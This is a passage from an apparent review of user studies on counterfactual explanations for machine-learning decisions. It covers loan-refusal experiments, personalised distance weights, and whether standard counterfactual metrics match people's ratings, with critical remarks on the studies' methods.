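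Each participant then saw five counterfactuals, all taken unchanged from 4,057 profiles that the researchers had collected. One was among those with the fewest differences from the participant, another was among the closest, and three were chosen at random. The researchers excluded profiles that would require impossible or very rare changes, such as losing a degree. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether each suggestion was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and whether they would carry it out.

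How reasonable people found an explanation was unrelated to the number of changes or the distance. People were most willing to act when the changes were very small, and about equally willing when they were moderate or large.

The comments help explain the difference. One participant would happily have worked longer hours to get the loan. Another, who was told only to change from junior college to university, asked "That's it?" and gave the explanation a low rating. A third, who would have had to rise from employee to company president and change nine other things, found the explanation entirely reasonable because the careers were so different.

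Participants were right to doubt that differences such as two more hours of remote work would secure a loan. The hidden rule refused every loan worth more than a quarter of the applicant's income, and the researchers had left income out of the profiles so that it would not dominate the ratings. Each profile belonged to someone who earned enough to qualify, but none of the differences that participants saw affected the decision. The study therefore shows that people can find a close counterfactual unconvincing, but it does not show how they would rate one that included the real reason.

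In a later experiment with 534 people, also about a car loan, Tominaga and colleagues found that those who rejected the AI's decision before seeing any advice considered the advice less reasonable and feasible. Some became more accepting if they felt the suggestions were realistic or explained the lender's criteria. A low rating can therefore reflect anger at the refusal as well as a poor counterfactual.

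### Choosing between two suggestions

Asking people to choose between two suggestions avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) used simulated loan applications with five features: income, credit score, loan amount, education and type of employer. In a pilot study, 20 online workers imagined that a lender had refused them a loan and chose between two ways to get approved in each of 20 scenarios.

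Choudhury and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs of counterfactuals. In each pair, one option was closer by ordinary distance, and the other was closer by a distance that gave more weight to features the researchers considered hard to change. Participants chose the option closer by ordinary distance in about 64% of cases, and the one with fewer changes in about 69%. The researchers' weights therefore predicted choices worse than no weights. One participant, for example, would rather have moved from a private company to a government job than borrowed less. Because the pairs were chosen to be difficult, these figures do not measure how often people prefer closer counterfactuals in general.

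Choudhury and colleagues then tried to learn each person's own weights. In two interviews of about an hour each, 41 people made choices between pairs of suggestions. The 25 choices in the first interview supplied the data for a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each feature a strength β. The probability that someone would rather change feature i than feature j is:

P(i over j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

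A feature that someone readily changes gets a high strength, so the researchers reverse the sign to get the cost of changing it, and scale the costs to add up to 1. These become the weights wⱼ in a weighted distance:

d_w(x, x′) = Σⱼ wⱼ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / rangeⱼ

In the second interview, people chose between a counterfactual with a low ordinary distance and one with a lower distance under their own weights. They chose the one based on their own weights 80.2% of the time. They chose a rounded monthly income, such as $5,500, over a precise one, such as $5,257.29, about half the time, so rounding made no difference.

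The interviewers also looked for limits on the changes people would accept. When someone preferred an increase in income, the interviewers raised the suggested income step by step until the person switched to the other option or rejected both. One participant could not realistically earn over 20% more without changing jobs, and another would not aim for a credit score above 780 because it would take years of on-time payments.

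### The acceptability and weighted-proximity model

Choudhury and colleagues combined the two findings in a model with two stages:

1. Discard any suggestion that changes a feature by more than the person's limit αⱼ for that feature. The remaining suggestions satisfy |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| ≤ αⱼ for every feature j.
2. From these, predict that the person will choose the one with the lowest weighted distance d_w.

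Suppose an applicant has a weight of 0.6 for income, 0.3 for credit score and 0.1 for the size of the loan. She could earn up to $8,000 more and raise her credit score by up to 60 points, but she cannot borrow more than $6,000 less. The features have ranges of $100,000, 500 points and $50,000:

| Suggestion | Ordinary distance | Weighted distance | Within her limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn $5,000 more | **0.05** | 0.030 | Yes |
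| Raise credit score by 40 points | 0.08 | 0.024 | Yes |
| Borrow $10,000 less | 0.20 | **0.020** | No |

Ordinary distance ranks the higher income first. Weighted distance alone ranks the smaller loan first, but that loan would not cover what she needs. The two-stage model discards the smaller loan and predicts that she will choose the higher credit score.

The model predicted choices correctly in 27 of 32 scenarios (84.37%), but with only 32 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 93%. Choudhury and colleagues had asked about limits in 369 scenarios, but kept only those where both options were acceptable, because the model's second stage applies only then. The test therefore measured how well the weights predict choices, not whether the limits are right. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that the result may partly reflect overfitting, because the scenarios came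 from the same interviews that inspired the model.

They also report a 34% improvement over ordinary distance, which seems to come from comparing 84% with the 63–64% in the pilot. Those figures come from different people choosing between different pairs. The 80.2% is better evidence that personal weights help, because it comes from 41 people who each made 15 choices, and the weights were learned in an earlier interview.

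The two interviews would be too long for most loan applicants, but Choudhury and colleagues point out that applicants can state their own limits, which a system can use as constraints. A case-based method could add these limits to its filter for fixed and one-way features. How to measure effort is still unsettled. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) write in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* that nobody had yet seriously benchmarked the usual cost functions from both a computational and a human perspective.

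### Do the usual metrics match people's ratings?

Benchmarks rank methods by computed metrics, on the assumption that better scores mean better explanations. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on three datasets, used to predict whether a mushroom is edible, which of seven weight categories a person belongs to, and whether a patient has heart disease. They generated counterfactuals with CFproto, the method that steers its search towards typical examples of the other class, and selected 85 valid ones with a wide range of metric scores (30 about mushrooms, 30 about obesity and 25 about heart disease).

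They calculated seven metrics for each counterfactual:

| Metric | What it measures | Usually better |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of features changed | Low |
| Proximity | L1 distance from the query | Low |
| Closeness | Average distance to the five nearest training records | Low |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to each other | High |
| Oracle score | Probability of the new class under one model, times its probability under a second | High |
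| Trust score | Distance to the nearest other class, divided by distance to the predicted class | High |
| Completeness | How much of the importance of the model's top five features belongs to changed features | High |

Diversity usually describes a set of counterfactuals, but here it applies to a single one. The trust score has nothing to do with how much anyone trusts the explanation. It uses the average distance to the three nearest training records in each class:

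trust score = d_other / d_predicted

If a counterfactual is 0.2 from the nearest records in its predicted class and 0.5 from those in the closest other class, its trust score is 2.5. A score below 1 means the counterfactual is closer to another class than to its predicted one.

The 167 participants each rated 12 counterfactuals, so each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants answered, on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The five answers were closely related, so Liedeker and colleagues averaged them into one quality score.

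When they combined the three datasets, only the trust score had a significant correlation with this quality score (r = 0.307). A correlation of that size accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were all weaker than 0.1. Within single datasets, some were much stronger:

| Dataset | Metrics | Correlations with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | Sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity, among others | −0.38 to −0.64 |
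| Obesity | Diversity, trust score and completeness | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | All seven | Weak, none significant |

### Which way the correlations point

Liedeker and colleagues interpret the mushroom results as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, and the obesity results as a preference for richer explanations. But 1 was the best answer and 4 the worst. A negative correlation between the number of changes and the ratings would then mean that counterfactuals with more changes got better ratings. The published interpretation is correct only if they reversed the scale before calculating the correlations, which the paper does not mention:

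| Result | If they reversed the scale | If they used it as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Trust score, all datasets | Higher scores went with better ratings | Higher scores went with worse ratings |
| Mushrooms | People preferred fewer and smaller changes | People preferred more and larger changes |
| Obesity | People preferred more complete and varied changes | People preferred less complete and varied changes |

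The published averages seem to use the original scale, on which 1 is best. Understandability has the lowest average, 1.87. If 4 were best, people would have found the explanations harder to understand than to accept as plausible, which is less likely. But the correlations may use a different scale. Until their direction is clear, the study can't support the claim that people prefer fewer changes or a higher trust score.

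The main conclusion holds either way. Some metrics had opposite relationships with ratings in different datasets, so improving a method's score on one of them might raise its ratings in one domain and lower them in another. Opposite relationships can also cancel out when researchers combine datasets, which may partly explain why six of the overall correlations were close to zero.

### Combining the metrics

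A combination of metrics might still predict ratings even when no single metric does. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of predictive model and measured R² on counterfactuals the models had not seen. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and a negative value means predictions worse than always guessing the average rating.

The average R² was negative for every kind of model reported, from −0.47 for random forests to −1.87 for XGBoost, a model that combines many small decision trees. The best R² for predicting satisfaction on the heart data was 0.33, from a random forest with three metrics, and adding more metrics made the predictions worse. The 0.33 is probably too optimistic because it is the highest of 127 results.

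The metrics may still contain useful information despite these failures. Each dataset had only 25 or 30 counterfactuals, which left each model 20 to 24 examples to learn from. For single metrics, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 or more within a dataset, so it could easily have missed a moderate one. Participants also agreed little with each other, and noisy ratings weaken any correlation.

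All the counterfactuals came from one method, which is designed to keep them close and plausible. If none of them was absurd, the study could not show whether plausibility metrics help filter out absurd ones. The participants were members of the public, and Liedeker and colleagues did not test what they knew about mushrooms or medicine. A cardiologist might rate the heart counterfactuals differently. The study is good evidence against substituting any of these metrics for people's judgments, but not against using them to catch obvious faults.

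### Comparisons between methods

*Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanation* reports that people rated counterfactuals from CARE, a method with several objectives, as more practical than those from a version of Wachter and colleagues' method. This suggests that criteria beyond distance can improve ratings, but it doesn't show which ones did.

Černý, Němeček and colleagues (2025) tested plausibility more directly in *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations*. Their system recommends shops to bank customers based on past purchases. It explains a recommendation by naming shops the customer had bought from and without which the recommended shop would have ranked lower. Some versions also favoured counterfactuals that resembled other customers' purchase histories. Twenty people rated how much sense the explanations made for recommendations they had received.

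The plausibility criterion did not improve participants' ratings. The highest-rated version did not use it, and scored significantly better than two otherwise similar versions that did. In a stricter setting, which guaranteed that the recommended shop would drop five places, adding the criterion made no significant difference. The highest-rated version also named the fewest shops, about three on average, and participants said they generally preferred shorter lists. The study had only 20 participants, but its result resembles that of the Alien Zoo.

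Methods can also differ in how many counterfactuals they offer. *Counterfactual Diversity* reports a credit-scoring experiment with 208 people. Participants understood the model better with two counterfactuals than with one, four or eight, and those who saw many said they would have preferred fewer. Making the counterfactuals more diverse improved neither understanding nor trust. The experiment did not test whether diversity helped people find a change they could make.

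### Why ratings can disagree with learning

In that experiment, people's preferences broadly matched what they learned, but that is not true of every study. With SafeLimit, people preferred counterfactuals to causal explanations but did not predict the app's decisions significantly better with them. Domnich and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Yin with the opposite result, in which counterfactuals improved understanding but did not reliably increase confidence or trust.

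One reason is that people may be rating a counterfactual's advice rather than the information it gives about the model. "If you were ten years younger, the bank would have approved you" would probably score badly on feasibility, which was closely related to satisfaction in CounterEval. But the applicant would learn from it that the model uses age, which would help her predict its other decisions.

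People also judge an explanation by what they already believe. Suppose a fault makes the DeepDrink app more likely to judge someone over the limit if they have eaten. The counterfactual "if you had not eaten, you would have been under the limit" could then correctly describe the app's behavior. Anyone who knows about alcohol would still rate it implausible, even though it would be useful to them because it reveals the fault.

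Domnich and colleagues describe research by Zemla and others in which people preferred explanations of everyday events that combined several causes, even when the added causes were not true. A counterfactual with unnecessary changes may therefore seem more complete but make it harder to see which change mattered. This could be why participants in Förster and colleagues' study preferred two or three changes to one.

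The number of explanations people see also matters. A series of small changes can show where a model's boundary lies, as it may have done for players of the Alien Zoo, but someone who rates a single small change may find it trivial, like the participant who asked "That's it?" People who rate explanations one at a time, without testing themselves on new cases, have no way to notice the benefit of a series.

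To separate these effects, researchers could give people explanations of a model with a known fault, and ask them to rate the explanations and predict the model's outputs. Explanations that expose the fault should improve people's predictions even if those explanations get low plausibility ratings.
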